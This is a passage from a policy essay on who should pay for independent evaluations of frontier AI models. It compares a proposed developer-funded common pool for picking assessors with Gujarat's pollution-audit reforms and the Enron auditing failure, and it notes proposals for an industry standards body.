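Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed in Tech Policy Press in July 2025 that developers pay into a common fund, and that the fund, not the developers, choose and pay the assessors. Each developer might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At the time, that was $10 million to $50 million for a top company, roughly what a large American company pays its financial auditors. An independent non-profit would run the fund, partly to avoid antitrust trouble, and the Frontier Model Forum could get it started.

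Koivula and Tlaie have Enron in mind, the energy company that collapsed in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from the company and ignored signs of fraud.

Their proposal includes some of what worked in Gujarat but not all of it.

| | Gujarat's new rules | The proposed fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | A random draw | The fund |
| Who pays | A central pool, at a flat rate | The fund |
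| Rechecks | 20% of readings, unannounced | A second pair of eyes, but no surprise checks |
| Pay for accuracy | From the second year | None |
| Limit on repeat work | Three years, as under the old rules | Rotation after a set period |
| If the company refuses an audit | It risks closure | No penalty |

Rotating auditors deserves less confidence than it usually gets, because replacing an auditor doesn't help if the new one also wants to please the client. Auditors in Gujarat were inventing pollution readings even though the state already barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

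The lack of rechecks is a more serious gap, but the fund could fill it by reserving part of its money for a second team to repeat some assessments without notice. Because ability is hard to measure, that team should start by checking how the company and the first evaluator behaved.

Evaluators need access from companies as well as money. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and finds that developers ran 68% of them internally. Some of the outside evaluators received funding from the developers they were helping to evaluate, and a small group of charities, companies and governments provides much of the money. A common fund could make evaluators less dependent on these funders, although they might then worry about offending the fund. Such a fund wouldn't change the internal tests or oblige developers to give outside evaluators access. Even in Gujarat,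 where a factory could be closed for missing an audit, about 30% of the factories filed no report in a given year, some because they disputed that the rule applied to them, and the new rules didn't change that.

Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, relays a CNN report that leaders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body to test advanced models before deployment. Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed the idea in an essay and modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. AI companies can't simply agree among themselves to do the same, because antitrust rules often limit how far an industry can punish its own members, as King and Lenox note. Without a law behind it, the new body could end up closer to Responsible Care.
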